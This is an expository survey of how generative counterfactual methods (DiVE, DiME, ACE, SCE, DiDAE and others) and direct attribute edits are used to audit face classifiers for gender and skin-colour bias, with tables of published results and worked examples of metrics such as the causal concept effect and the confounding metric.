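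| Method | Non-trivial explanations | Attributes changed per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 5.12% | 3.74 |
| xGEM with DiVE's architecture | 18.56% | 6.92 |
| The same, with a *β*-TCVAE | 34.62% | 6.70 |
| DiVE | 43.51% | 4.81 |
| DiVE<sub>Fisher</sub> | 42.99% | 4.82 |
| DiVE<sub>FisherSpectral</sub> | 51.07% | 4.58 |

Most of the improvement came without locking. The *β*-TCVAE alone nearly doubled xGEM's share. Locking by strength alone made no difference to DiVE, but the grouping added about eight percentage points. Progressive Exaggeration changed the fewest attributes but also gave the fewest non-trivial explanations, so a good sparsity score may partly reflect trivial explanations.

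A non-trivial explanation in this sense need not reveal a bias. The two classifiers could also disagree because the change is too faint to see or because the generator has distorted the face. The methods differed much less when people judged the images. Twenty people looked at counterfactuals made from 160 photographs and said whether the target attribute was present. They disagreed with the classifier on 41.90% of images from DiVE<sub>FisherSpectral</sub>, 38.65% from DiVE and 38.37% from xGEM with DiVE's architecture. Their answers correlated with the second classifier's at only 0.17 to 0.37, depending on the method. The two tests used different images, but the automatic one probably overstates DiVE's advantage.

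Rodríguez and colleagues also tested DiVE on pictures of letters in which they had planted a confounding attribute. They gave each of 16 letters its own set of similar-looking fonts, so a classifier could recognise a letter by its font. Although they trained the VAE on 32 other characters, DiVE still found pictures that changed the classifier's prediction but not the second classifier's, and the versions that used Fisher information did so more often than plain DiVE. A generator can therefore expose a bias without training on the biased data, at least for small black-and-white letters.

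### When the bias is the strongest signal

Locking the most influential latent numbers helps only if they control the target attribute. Rodríguez and colleagues say only that this is "likely". It may well be false for a smile detector trained on smiling men and non-smiling women, because the numbers that control the jaw, hair and makeup could rank highest in the Fisher ranking. With those numbers locked, the search would have to change the mouth. The auditor would see a woman who starts to smile but still looks like a woman, and might wrongly conclude that the detector has no gender bias.

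DiVE<sub>Fisher</sub> offers some protection because it locks the top chunk for only one explanation in the set. In a set of eight, the other seven could still change gender. The danger is greatest for an auditor who looks only at the explanation with the top chunk locked, expecting it to be the most revealing.

DiVE<sub>FisherSpectral</sub> has a different weakness. Two latent numbers that both strongly affect the score tend to have a large off-diagonal entry, whatever they depict, so the clustering could put smile and gender in the same group. DiVE makes only one explanation per group, and that explanation might show only the smile. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss important explanations, and suggest using more groups or more explanations per group.

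A simple precaution is to run the search without locks as well. If gender is the strongest signal, the unlocked search has a good chance of changing it. If the unlocked search only adds smiles, the locked searches can show what else affects the score.

### Adding noise and removing it under guidance

DiVE still relied on a VAE, with the loss of detail that this brings. From 2022, researchers began to use diffusion models instead. A diffusion model learns to make images by reversing a process that gradually buries them in noise. After *t* steps of that process, a photograph *x* has become

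*z*<sub>*t*</sub> = √*α*<sub>*t*</sub> *x* + √(1 − *α*<sub>*t*</sub>) *ε*,

where *ε* is random noise and *α*<sub>*t*</sub> falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. When *α*<sub>*t*</sub> is 0.81, the mixture contains the photograph at 0.9 of its strength and the noise at 0.44. When *α*<sub>*t*</sub> is 0.01, the photograph is down to 0.1 and practically invisible.

A neural network learns to remove the noise one step at a time. Given a noisy picture and its step number, it estimates the average *μ*(*z*<sub>*t*</sub>) and the spread *Σ*(*z*<sub>*t*</sub>) of the slightly cleaner pictures that could have come before. The program draws one of these at random and repeats this until no noise is left. If it starts from pure noise, the result is a new face. If it starts from a photograph with a moderate amount of noise, the result keeps the pose and general layout, while the network redraws the details.

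To steer the result, the program shifts the average at every step:

*z*<sub>*t*−1</sub> ~ *N*(*μ*(*z*<sub>*t*</sub>) − *Σ*(*z*<sub>*t*</sub>)∇*L*, *Σ*(*z*<sub>*t*</sub>))

Here *N* is the normal distribution and ∇*L* is the gradient of a loss that is low when the picture has the desired property. If the property is a high smile score, each step moves the picture slightly towards a higher score, while the denoising network keeps it looking like a face.

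### DiME: guidance from an ordinary classifier

The classifier being explained has usually been trained on clean photographs, so its outputs on noisy ones mean little. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) solved this problem with a method called DiME. At every step, DiME completes the denoising in a separate run to get a clean face, runs the classifier on that face and computes the gradient there. It then uses the gradient to guide the next denoising step on the noisy image. A second loss keeps the clean face similar to the original.

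DiME uses the mixing formula above because computing the gradient through the whole side branch would take too much memory. With the noise held fixed, changing *z*<sub>*t*</sub> by one unit changes the clean picture by 1/√*α*<sub>*t*</sub>, so DiME multiplies the gradient by that factor.

The side branches make DiME much more likely to change the classifier's answer. In a comparison on a small set of faces, DiME changed the answer for 97.9% of them. The rate fell to 19.7% when Jeanneret and colleagues gave the noisy pictures directly to the classifier, and to 8.6% with no guidance at all. The branches also require a lot of computation. DiME starts 60 steps from the clean end, and a branch from step 60 takes 60 runs of the network, one from step 59 takes 59, and so on, for a total of 1,830. Jeanneret and colleagues report about 1,800 for each explanation.

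DiME needs only one diffusion model, trained on faces without labels, so biased and unbiased classifiers can share a generator, as with xGEM. Its pictures are also much better, with an FID of 3.17 on CelebA smiles, compared with the 29.4 that Rodríguez and colleagues reported for DiVE. Part of this gap is because DiME leaves much of the original photograph in place.

Jeanneret and colleagues also recomputed DiVE's explanations and found that they changed the smile classifier's answer for only 44.6% of faces. Letting the search run for 100 steps instead of 20 raised this to 92.0%, but the share of faces still recognized as the same person fell from 97.3% to 73.4%. DiVE's published quality scores thus came partly from the faces that were easiest to change.

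DiME has no mechanism for avoiding trivial explanations. Its explanations vary because of the random noise, and they scored 0.213 on a measure of visible difference, compared with 0.044 for plain DiVE and 0.086 for its spectral version. But two smiling faces with different skin texture also count as different on this measure, so the higher score does not show that DiME uncovers more of what the classifier relies on.

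Jeanneret and colleagues also did not test DiME on the usual biased smile detector. They considered a complete link between two attributes too extreme, since CelebA has many partial links, and proposed a score based on those instead. DiME and DiVE scored almost the same despite the tenfold difference in FID, so better image quality did not bring a comparable improvement in revealing correlations.

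### What ACE, TIME and FastDiME changed

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie followed DiME with ACE, in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023). ACE changes the photograph's pixels directly, as an adversarial attack does, but filters the altered photograph before passing it to the classifier. According to *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025), the filter adds noise up to a chosen depth, then removes it with the diffusion model. ACE then computes how the original pixels should change to improve the classifier's answer. A faint adversarial pattern has little effect because the filter mostly removes it, while a raised corner of the mouth survives. This pushes the attack towards changes that a person can see, even if the classifier itself is easy to mislead with noise.

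A last step restores the original pixels where little has changed and uses the diffusion model to smooth the joins. This keeps the explanation sparse, but the step doesn't use the classifier. Weng, Pegios and colleagues point out in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* that the classifier's prediction could change back during this step.

DiME and ACE both need gradients from the classifier. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), by the same three researchers, introduced TIME, which needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. TIME uses a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions. In a process called distillation, it transfers what the classifier treats as typical of each class to this model. The model can then redraw a photograph as a member of the other class. TIME would suit an outside auditor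 who has no copy of the smile detector.

The drawback is that text-to-image models give less control over what changes in the image. A model that has learned what "smiling" faces look like may change everything that goes with the label, which is the same risk as with Progressive Exaggeration's discriminator.

Weng and colleagues tackled DiME's cost. Their method, FastDiME (2024), replaces each side branch with a single estimate of the clean picture. If the network's guess at the noise is *ε̄*, the mixing formula gives

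*x̄*<sub>*t*</sub> = (*z*<sub>*t*</sub> − √(1 − *α*<sub>*t*</sub>) *ε̄*) / √*α*<sub>*t*</sub>.

A pixel with a true value of 0.6, *α*<sub>*t*</sub> = 0.81 and noise of 1 has a noisy value of about 0.98. If the network predicts the noise as 0.9, the estimate of the true value is about 0.65. The estimated image is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so it can be blurry, but FastDiME uses it only to compute gradients. Weng and colleagues report a twentyfold speed-up over comparable methods with similar image quality.

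FastDiME also limits changes to part of the picture. During denoising, it compares the estimated clean picture with the original, makes a mask of the areas that differ most and restores the original everywhere else. Because guidance continues throughout, the final picture has been checked against the classifier, which ACE's last step does not ensure. The mask works best for small features such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. Gender involves most of the face, so a tight mask could block some of the changes needed.

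Weng and colleagues tested FastDiME on known confounding attributes by training classifiers on three sets of images, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the images with the target attribute also had the confounding attribute. On CelebA, the target attribute was age and the confounding attribute was smiling. In the medical images, the confounding attributes were pacemakers, chest drains and ruler marks. The researchers then used FastDiME to add or remove the confounding attribute and measured how much each classifier's score changed. If the score changed more for classifiers trained on more biased data, this would indicate that the change measures reliance on the attribute. The usual procedure is the reverse: the method edits an image to change the classifier's answer, and the auditor looks for what else has changed.

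### Locking a feature after it has appeared

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to image quality and to keeping changes small. It proposes instead that an explanation should reflect what the classifier mainly responds to (fidelity), change few things at once (understandability) and offer enough different alternatives to act on (sufficiency). The paper's method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), adds a mechanism for each property to a diffusion model.

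For fidelity, SCE trains a copy of the classifier that gives nearly the same answers but has smoother gradients. A classifier's score can have small dips and bumps even among realistic faces, and a search can cross the boundary at one of these without finding a feature the classifier uses more generally. The smoother copy gives the search a better overall direction, and SCE still checks the result against the original classifier. For understandability, SCE restores unimportant areas after every search step, whereas ACE does so only at the end.

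For sufficiency, SCE locks whatever its earlier explanations changed. If the first explanation for a smile detector changes the hair, the next one must leave the hair unchanged. Unlike DiVE's Fisher locks, this lock does not depend on a guess about which features are trivial. A strong gender signal can appear in the first explanation, before SCE has locked anything. A weaker signal that overlaps with the first explanation may be harder to find, because SCE also locks areas of the picture, and smile and gender both involve the mouth.

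Bender and colleagues tested SCE on smile detectors with a planted link between smiling and a copyright tag in the corner of the photo. They counted how often each method changed the detector's prediction, and then how often the same picture also changed the prediction of a second copy. A picture that changes only the original detector's prediction probably exploits a quirk of that network. The last column below is the product of the two rates.

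| Method | Changed the detector's answer | Of these, also changed the copy's | Share of all faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 9% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 94% |

DiME appears successful in the first column, but most of its pictures had no effect on the copy. SCE's lead was smaller with a vision transformer, a different type of network, where its combined rate was 42% and ACE's was 32%. ACE did better than SCE on an ordinary smile detector without a planted tag, scoring 99.0% and 98.0% in the two columns against SCE's 81.0% and 92.6%. The test may also favour SCE, because Bender and colleagues made the second copy by distillation, much as SCE makes the copy it searches.

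In a harder test on synthetic data, each image contained a small square on a plain background. The classifier should have used the square's brightness, which was linked to the background's. SCE changed the classifier's answer for every image, compared with 31.9% for DiME and 3.4% for ACE. SCE's rate fell to 2.0% without the smoother copy, and its diversity score fell from 95.5 to 7.4 without the locks.

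SCE also revealed a gender bias that nobody had planted. For a blond-hair detector trained on CelebA, some explanations darkened the hair, while others changed features that distinguish men from women, in one case by adding a beard. Explanations for the ordinary smile detector included heavy makeup over the mouth and black outlines around the face. Such changes reveal a weakness in the detector, but it is less clear what an auditor should call that weakness.

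### LeapFactual: moving between classes without gradients

LeapFactual, by Cao and colleagues, instead uses flow matching, which trains a network to move points from one distribution to another, here from random noise to the latent codes of real images. In training, the program picks a noise point *z*<sub>0</sub> and an image's code *z*<sub>1</sub>, then computes a point on the line between them, (1 − *t*)*z*<sub>0</sub> + *tz*<sub>1</sub>, and adds a little noise. The network receives this point, the time *t* and the classifier's label for the image, and learns to predict *z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>0</sub>, the direction from the noise point to the image's code.

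To explain a classifier's answer, LeapFactual runs the flow backwards from the image's code using the current label, such as "not smiling". This removes the information that goes with the label and leaves the rest, such as pose. LeapFactual then runs the flow forwards using the label "smiling". Doing this at full strength would replace the old class completely, so LeapFactual repeats it in small steps and stops when the classifier's answer changes.

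The method needs the classifier's labels but not its gradients, so it could also explain people's judgements. Cao and colleagues simulated this by using CLIP, an image-and-text model, to label artificial faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels as smiling or not. After five steps, 70.6% of 1,024 faces had the intended label, and after twenty steps, 99.3% did. They also tested the method on images of handwritten digits and galaxies, but not on data with a planted confounding attribute, and they left shortcut learning to future work.

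A second version of LeapFactual continues past the classifier's boundary until the image is a typical member of the target class. This produces better training images when the boundary is in the wrong place. For an audit, the version that stops at the boundary seems more useful, because the auditor is looking for faces that the detector wrongly classifies as smiling.

LeapFactual shares the risk noted for TIME and Progressive Exaggeration, because its flow also learns whatever goes with each label in the training images.

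### One concept at a time

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, January 2026) presents DiDAE, a method that lets the user choose which concept to change. It uses a foundation model, a large network trained for general use, without changing it. For faces, this model is CLIP, which turns a photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. A dictionary then divides the embedding into directions, each meant to stand for one concept. A diffusion model turns the edited embedding back into a face, using a second code to preserve details such as the background.

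This version can build the dictionary in two ways. If the images have attribute labels, DiDAE rotates the axes of the embedding so that each lines up as closely as possible with one attribute. Otherwise it uses the directions in which the embeddings vary most, which may not match any concept a person would recognise.

To explain a particular classifier, DiDAE approximates it with a linear score **w** · **z** on the embedding **z**. It then moves the embedding along one direction **v** until the score has the same size and the opposite sign:

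**z**′ = **z** − 2 (**w** · **z**) / (**w** · **v**) **v**

This takes one calculation instead of a search. But if the classifier hardly uses a direction, **w** · **v** is tiny and the move becomes very large. With a score of 2, a direction with **w** · **v** = 0.5 requires a move of 8 units, while one with **w** · **v** = 0.01 requires 400, far beyond any real face.

The full version of *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) fixes this by having DiDAE move each concept only as far as the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images. If this does not change the classifier's answer, the classifier probably does not rely much on that concept.

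Both versions were tested on a blond-hair detector with a deliberately planted gender bias. Gender matched hair colour in 98% of its training data. The table shows the share of explanations in the October test that changed the answers of both the detector and a distilled copy of it, and the speed on one graphics processor.

| Method | Changed both answers | Explanations per second |
|---|---|---|
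| FastDiME | 8.4% | 1.5 |
| DiME | 19.5% | 0.02 |
| ACE | 25.0% | 0.03 |
| DiDAE | 58.9% | 14.3 |
| SCE | 96.5% | 0.02 |

In January, DiDAE's rate had been 42.0%. SCE remained well ahead, but Bender and colleagues found that it often painted masks and textures onto faces, which can change both classifiers' predictions without meaning anything to a person. DiDAE scored higher for diversity, 71.8 against 22.8. In selected examples, it changed either hair colour or apparent sex in a way that looked like ordinary photo editing. Retraining the detector with DiDAE's images removed 35.5% of the remaining error, compared with 23.4% for SCE's.

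DiDAE had an advantage in this test because its dictionary came from CelebA's attribute labels and so already included a direction for "Male". An auditor who does not suspect gender, or has no labels for it, would not have that direction to try.

The October version therefore adds a way to search a ready-made dictionary for the directions that matter to a classifier. The search first uses a form of regression to pick out a small number of candidates. It then edits pictures using these candidates, runs the real classifier on them, and counts an explanation as a success only if the prediction changes and the intended concept has moved in the intended direction. Finally, it ranks the candidates by their number of successes.

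Bender and colleagues tried this on a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats that they had trained to rely on water jets, using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. The water jet direction ranked first, with 92 confirmed changes. A direction automatically named "hertfordshire" had the second-highest count based on embeddings alone, with 309 changes, but the final check confirmed only 4 of them in the finished pictures.

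In a classifier of freight and passenger cars with no planted bias, the ranking found graffiti, which earlier researchers had reported, and a previously unreported view down railway tracks. A person still had to look at the pictures to decide which directions were legitimate evidence, because the names could mislead. The direction named "bin", for example, changed the body of the car. Many of the railway edits also redrew the whole scene instead of adding tracks. Bender and colleagues suspect that faces are easier because they resemble one another more than railway scenes do, but they did not run the ranking on faces, only on numbers, animals and vehicles.

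## Changing gender directly and watching the smile score

Most of the generators described so far start by changing the classifier's answer. An auditor who already suspects that gender influences a smile classifier can instead edit a woman's face to look male, keep the expression the same, and check whether the smile score changes. Weng and colleagues used the same approach when they added smiles to faces and measured how age classifiers responded.

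This test also measures weak reliance on gender. If making women's faces look male raises their smile scores by 0.05 on average, few predictions will flip. A generator that starts from the prediction, such as Progressive Exaggeration, might then never alter gender, but an auditor who changes gender directly would still see the 0.05 increase.

### Moving faces along one direction

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) tested a smile detector this way in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*. They trained the detector on CelebA photographs without deliberately introducing a bias. They also trained a GAN that generates a face *G*(*z*) from a latent code *z* of 128 numbers, and an encoder that estimates the code of a given photograph.

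To find the direction for an attribute such as heavy makeup, they took the codes of 800 photographs with that label and 800 without it, and fitted a linear classifier to 80% of them, which separates the two groups with a flat boundary. The direction *d* is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to that boundary, so adding *d* to a face's code should add makeup, and subtracting *d* should remove it.

Women in CelebA smile more and wear more makeup than men, so a direction fitted to a random sample would point partly towards smiling. Denton and colleagues therefore chose photographs in which smiling was equally common with and without the attribute. They also balanced the "Male" label, to help separate makeup and beards from other features associated with gender.

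They measured the detector's sensitivity to a direction as

*S*(*d*) = E[ *f*(*G*(*z* + *d*)) − *f*(*G*(*z*)) ],

the average change in the smile score over many random faces. They also counted how often one step along *d* flipped the detector's answer:

| Change to the face | Unsmiling faces that became "smiling" | Smiling faces that became "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 16.3% | 1.7% |
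| Heavy makeup | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| No beard | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Younger | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Stubble | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 0.9% | 12.4% |

"Smiling" and "unsmiling" here refer to the detector's first answer. Facial hair pushed the answer towards "not smiling" and makeup pushed it towards "smiling", which fits the link between women and smiles in CelebA. The detector's errors follow the same pattern on real photographs, where a generator could not have affected the result. It missed 11.2% of men's smiles and 5.0% of women's, and it wrongly reported a smile for 16.5% of women who weren't smiling and 11.9% of men who weren't.

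The flip rates are evidence of bias only if the edit leaves the mouth unchanged. Denton and colleagues checked this by eye and found that the expression did not change for many directions, including youth, stubble and heavy makeup. The direction for high cheekbones visibly changed the mouth, so they set its result aside. They left a larger check with human viewers to future work. Lipstick has the highest flip rate in the table but is the hardest case to judge, because the edit alters the mouth.

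### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave this kind of measurement a general definition. For an attribute *C* that is either present (1) or absent (0), a classifier *f* and images *I*, the causal concept effect is

CaCE(*C*, *f*) = E[ *f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1) ] − E[ *f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0) ].

The "do" means that someone sets the attribute in every image and changes nothing else. Without it, the formula would compare images that already have the attribute with images that lack it, and the two groups may differ in many other ways.

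For example, suppose an auditor has 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, and a detector that scores any face 0.2 higher if it looks male:

| Expression | Score if the face looks male | Score if it looks female | Men in the set | Women in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.9 | 0.7 | 30 | 70 |
| Not smiling | 0.3 | 0.1 | 70 | 30 |

The men's photographs average 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, and the women's average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52. The difference of −0.04 wrongly suggests that the detector slightly favours women. To find the causal concept effect, the auditor makes a male and a female version of each of the 200 faces. Half of the faces are smiling, so the male versions average 0.60 and the female versions 0.40. The causal concept effect is the difference between these averages, +0.20, which is the detector's actual bias towards men.

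If a detector ignored gender and scored every smiling face 0.9 and every other face 0.1, changing gender would have an effect of 0. The plain comparison would still give −0.32, only because more of the women are smiling.

Goyal and colleagues checked the definition on drawings of a single bar, where they could change the colour exactly. The classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red, the plain comparison gave colour an importance of 0.21, but the true effect was 0.00. When the split was 99% to 1%, the plain comparison gave 1.00 and the true effect was 0.58. The strong correlation in the training data led the classifier to use colour, but the plain comparison overestimated the effect.

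The CelebA classifier predicted gender, and the attribute edited was eyeglasses. A VAE that takes the attribute as a separate input edited the photographs. In one training set, 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. The classifier trained on it gave one test photograph a 0.88 probability of showing a woman, and removing the glasses lowered this to 0.40, an effect of 0.48. When 60% of the women and 40% of the men in the training set wore glasses, removing the glasses from another photograph lowered the probability only from 0.94 to 0.92.

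These are only two photographs, but Goyal and colleagues ran the same test with blond hair over the whole test set. The average effect was 0.05 when 60% of the women and 40% of the men were blond, and 0.47 when the split was 95% to 5%. The plain comparison gave 0.15 and 0.64 for the same splits. A second generator, StarGAN, produced almost the same effects as the VAE, which is reassuring, although two generators can share a fault. On the bars with the 99% to 1% split, editing existing images this way gave an effect of only 0.30, about half the true effect.

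Goyal and colleagues therefore suggest two checks on the generator. Editing the target attribute should have a large effect, and editing something irrelevant should have almost none. For a smile detector, the first check would add a smile, and the second might add a random mark unrelated to smiling.

### A skin-colour bias in an "attractive" classifier

*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) uses direct editing to test a classifier of CelebA's "Attractive" label. The generator follows a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes affect which others. If the graph has an arrow from age to grey hair, making a face older can also turn its hair grey. The user must supply the graph, and a wrong graph leads to wrong edits.

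Their bias score is the share of faces whose label changes from "not attractive" to "attractive", minus the share that changes the other way. They compared the edits with two ordinary image transformations, mirroring the photograph and brightening it:

| Change | Labels that flipped | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 7.3% | −0.009 |
| More brightness | 19.2% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 0.018 |
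| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 0.073 |

Brightening the photographs flipped more labels than any of the edits, but about equally in both directions, so its score is close to zero. When the edit combined brown hair and pale skin, 94% of the flips were towards "attractive". Brown hair alone scored only 0.041, so most of the effect seems to come from the skin.

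The two transformations were weak comparisons because neither could be expected to isolate a skin-colour bias. A mirror image has the same skin colour as the original, and brightening changes the whole picture. A harder test would have compared the classifier's answers for real photographs with and without the "Pale Skin" label. The edits did help repair the classifier, however. When Dash and colleagues retrained it to give each face and its edited version similar outputs, the score for black hair and pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, while accuracy changed by only 0.3 percentage points.

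### The auditor has to suspect the attribute

A direct edit tests only the attribute the auditor chose. Once a generator exists, testing more attributes takes little extra work. Denton and colleagues tested a large set of CelebA's labels, but they could not find a direction for an unlabelled feature, such as a watermark.

Even a careful list of features to test can miss one. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues tested gender classifiers by editing skin colour, hair length and gender in artificial faces, and had people rate these and other features. They noticed only afterwards that earrings, which were not on their list, might also matter. Agents that choose their own edits can try more possibilities, and generators that start from the prediction don't need a list.

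### What counts as an edit to gender

Denton and colleagues chose not to edit the "Male" attribute, and Dash and colleagues followed their example. Denton and colleagues argue that such an edit would change a set of features that CelebA's labellers associated with men, and that publishing the results could reinforce the idea that men and women should look a certain way. They recommend editing more objective features, such as beards and makeup.

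Editing cues separately helps an auditor because "the detector responds to lipstick" is a more precise finding than "the detector responds to gender". But separate edits could miss a detector that responds weakly to each of a dozen cues and strongly to all of them together.

Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, edited gender directly. They trained an encoder to leave gender out of the latent code, so that a second network could not predict it from the code, and gave gender to the decoder as a separate number. They also made smiling and age separate inputs and held them fixed. They kept only the changes to the facial skin, so the hair and background stayed unchanged.

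Researchers made seven versions of each photograph, from very feminine to very masculine, and sent them to image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. For each label, they calculated a slope, which is the change in the label's frequency per unit towards masculine, divided by its frequency for the neutral faces. IBM's "scientist" label had a slope of 0.254. If 10% of the neutral faces received that label, each unit towards masculine would add about 2.5 percentage points. Google's "nurse" label had a slope of −0.073, so it became less common as faces became more masculine.

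Restricting the edit to the skin makes the result easier to interpret, but the test then misses bias that depends on other features. A smile detector that relied on long hair would show no effect, even though hair is one of the main cues to gender in CelebA.

### What else changes with gender

The opposite problem is an edit that changes too much, which may have happened when Joo and Kärkkäinen varied race. When they made faces look Black, Clarifai returned the labels "cheerful" and "happiness" slightly more often. Clarifai's classifier may link race with cheerfulness, or the edit may have altered the expression despite the fixed smile setting, and the slope alone isn't enough to tell which.

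Balakrishnan and colleagues found that their first direction for shorter hair also made faces look more masculine, because the directions for hair length and gender overlapped. If moving one unit along the hair direction also moves a face 0.6 units along the gender direction, subtracting 0.6 times the gender direction removes the overlap. They did this for every pair of attributes, and the unwanted gender change disappeared from their examples. An auditor of a smile detector could remove the smile direction from the gender direction in the same way.

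In addition to this correction, the researchers collected ratings of 13,000 images. Five people rated each image for eight features, including smiling, makeup and apparent gender. The 520,000 ratings took about ten hours to collect and, at 1.2 cents each, would have cost about $6,200. With these ratings, the researchers could use a regression to estimate the effect of one feature while controlling for accidental changes in the others.

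On ordinary portraits of members of parliament, the gender classifiers made the most errors on women with dark skin. When tested on the edited faces, however, they had more difficulty with women with short hair, and skin colour made no consistent difference. Hair length and skin colour are correlated in the portraits, so anyone testing on those photographs alone could easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

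In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) measured how much features correlated with gender can distort a result. They studied four collections of photographs used to test vision-language models, which take both images and text. First they trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from one kind of surrounding information at a time. The classifiers were 71% to 81% accurate when given a list of the objects in the picture, and 58% to 66% accurate when given the background with the person blacked out. With lighting alone, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing in three of the four collections.

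They then made small changes to these features and measured gender bias again. For models that answer questions, the bias score was the difference between men and women in how often the model answered "yes" to questions such as whether the person could become a teacher. Slightly blurring the background changed this score by up to 175%. For CLIP-type models, which match images with text, a slight blur changed the bias score by up to 43%. Hiding 10% of the objects changed the score of the question-answering model LLaVA-OneVision by 20% on average. In one collection, hiding objects moved another model, Qwen2-VL, from least biased to second most biased.

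The largest percentages partly reflect small starting values. An increase from 0.006 to 0.016 would count as a change of 167%, although both gaps are tiny. The photographs also show whole scenes, so the figures do not apply to cropped faces, where hair and makeup are more likely to vary with gender. The changes in ranking matter more, because an auditor might use the ranking to choose a model. Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing each bias score together with its sensitivity to image edits. They avoided generative editing in their own tests because a generator can add biases.

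Image editors have since become much better, but they still make unrequested changes. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Google's Nano Banana Pro to turn 48 photographs of people at work into 480 versions that differed in race and gender. They instructed the editor to keep the expression, apparent age, clothing and background. Even so, 12.1% of the versions differed in expression from the usual one for their photograph, according to a vision-language model. Most of these changes came from a small number of photographs.

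Chen and colleagues were testing guesses about salary, education and safety, so expression was a side issue in their study. When they removed the versions with a changed expression, the pattern of results for safety stayed nearly the same (correlation of 0.94).

In an audit of a smile detector, the same fault would change the smiles themselves. Suppose that making faces look male also removes one smile in ten. The detector that ignored gender in the earlier example would then average 0.46 on the male versions and 0.50 on the female ones, a false effect of −0.04. For the biased detector, the measured effect would fall from 0.20 to 0.17. The auditor can avoid most of this error by having people who haven't seen the detector's scores compare the expressions in each pair, then discarding the pairs that don't match.

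## Scoring gender change with a second classifier

People can easily see whether gender differs between two versions of a face, but a validation set produces thousands of pairs. Researchers therefore pass each counterfactual to an oracle classifier, a separate network trained to recognise gender. The confounding metric is the share of counterfactuals whose predicted gender differs from the gender of the original face. A single number makes it easy to compare two classifiers, but several factors can raise or lower it.

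### How the confounding metric works

Joshi and colleagues introduced the metric in 2018 to score the counterfactuals from xGEM. For *N* photographs, it is

(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> 1[*g*(*x̃*<sub>*i*</sub>) ≠ *a*<sub>*i*</sub>].

Here *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the gender label of photograph *i*, *x̃*<sub>*i*</sub> is its counterfactual, and *g*(*x̃*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the oracle's prediction for that counterfactual. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the prediction differs from the label and 0 if it matches.

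Suppose a smile detector classifies ten faces as not smiling, and a generator alters each one until the detector's answer is "smiling". These invented results show how the count works:

| Face | Label of the original | Oracle's answer for the counterfactual | Gender changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman | man | yes |
| 2 | woman | woman | no |
| 3 | woman | man | yes |
| 4 | woman | woman | no |
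| 5 | woman | woman | no |
| 6 | woman | man | yes |
| 7 | man | man | no |
| 8 | man | man | no |
| 9 | man | woman | yes |
| 10 | man | man | no |

Four of the ten faces changed gender, so the metric is 40%. If the detector learned from smiling men, the three changes from woman to man fit its bias, but the one change from man to woman is probably an accident. The metric counts all four equally, although the share of men rose by only 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%.

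The metric also does not count partial changes. If the oracle's probability of "man" for face 2 rose from 0.05 to 0.45, the face would have become much more masculine, but the oracle would still classify it as "woman" and the count would stay the same.

The oracle must not use the target attribute to recognise gender. An oracle that had learned to associate smiling with women might change its answer for a man if he smiled. Joshi and colleagues were studying hair colour, so they required their oracle to have the same error rates for black-haired and blond people, a condition called equalised odds. At first its false negative rate was 0.2% for black hair and 1.8% for blond hair. They recalibrated it so that both rates were 1.8%, which lowered its accuracy on black-haired people from 99.7% to 98.9%.

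They then scored their two hair-colour classifiers. The table shows how often xGEM's counterfactuals changed gender:

| Original face | Trained on all faces | Trained on black-haired men and blond women |
|---|---|---|
| Black-haired men | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Black-haired women | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Blond men | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Blond women | 4.8% | 50.2% |
| All faces | 17.0% | 43.2% |

The breakdown by group is more informative than the totals. The classifier with the planted bias should push black-haired men towards "blond woman" and blond women towards "black-haired man", and these two groups have high rates of gender change. Black-haired women already have the gender that the classifier associates with blond hair, so their gender should not need to change.

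The 45.5% for the other classifier is harder to interpret because the metric can't distinguish between two possible causes. The group and overall figures imply that men make up only about 6% of the blond faces. The classifier may have learned CelebA's natural link between blond hair and women, or the generator may have seen so few blond men that it tended to draw a woman whenever it lightened the hair.

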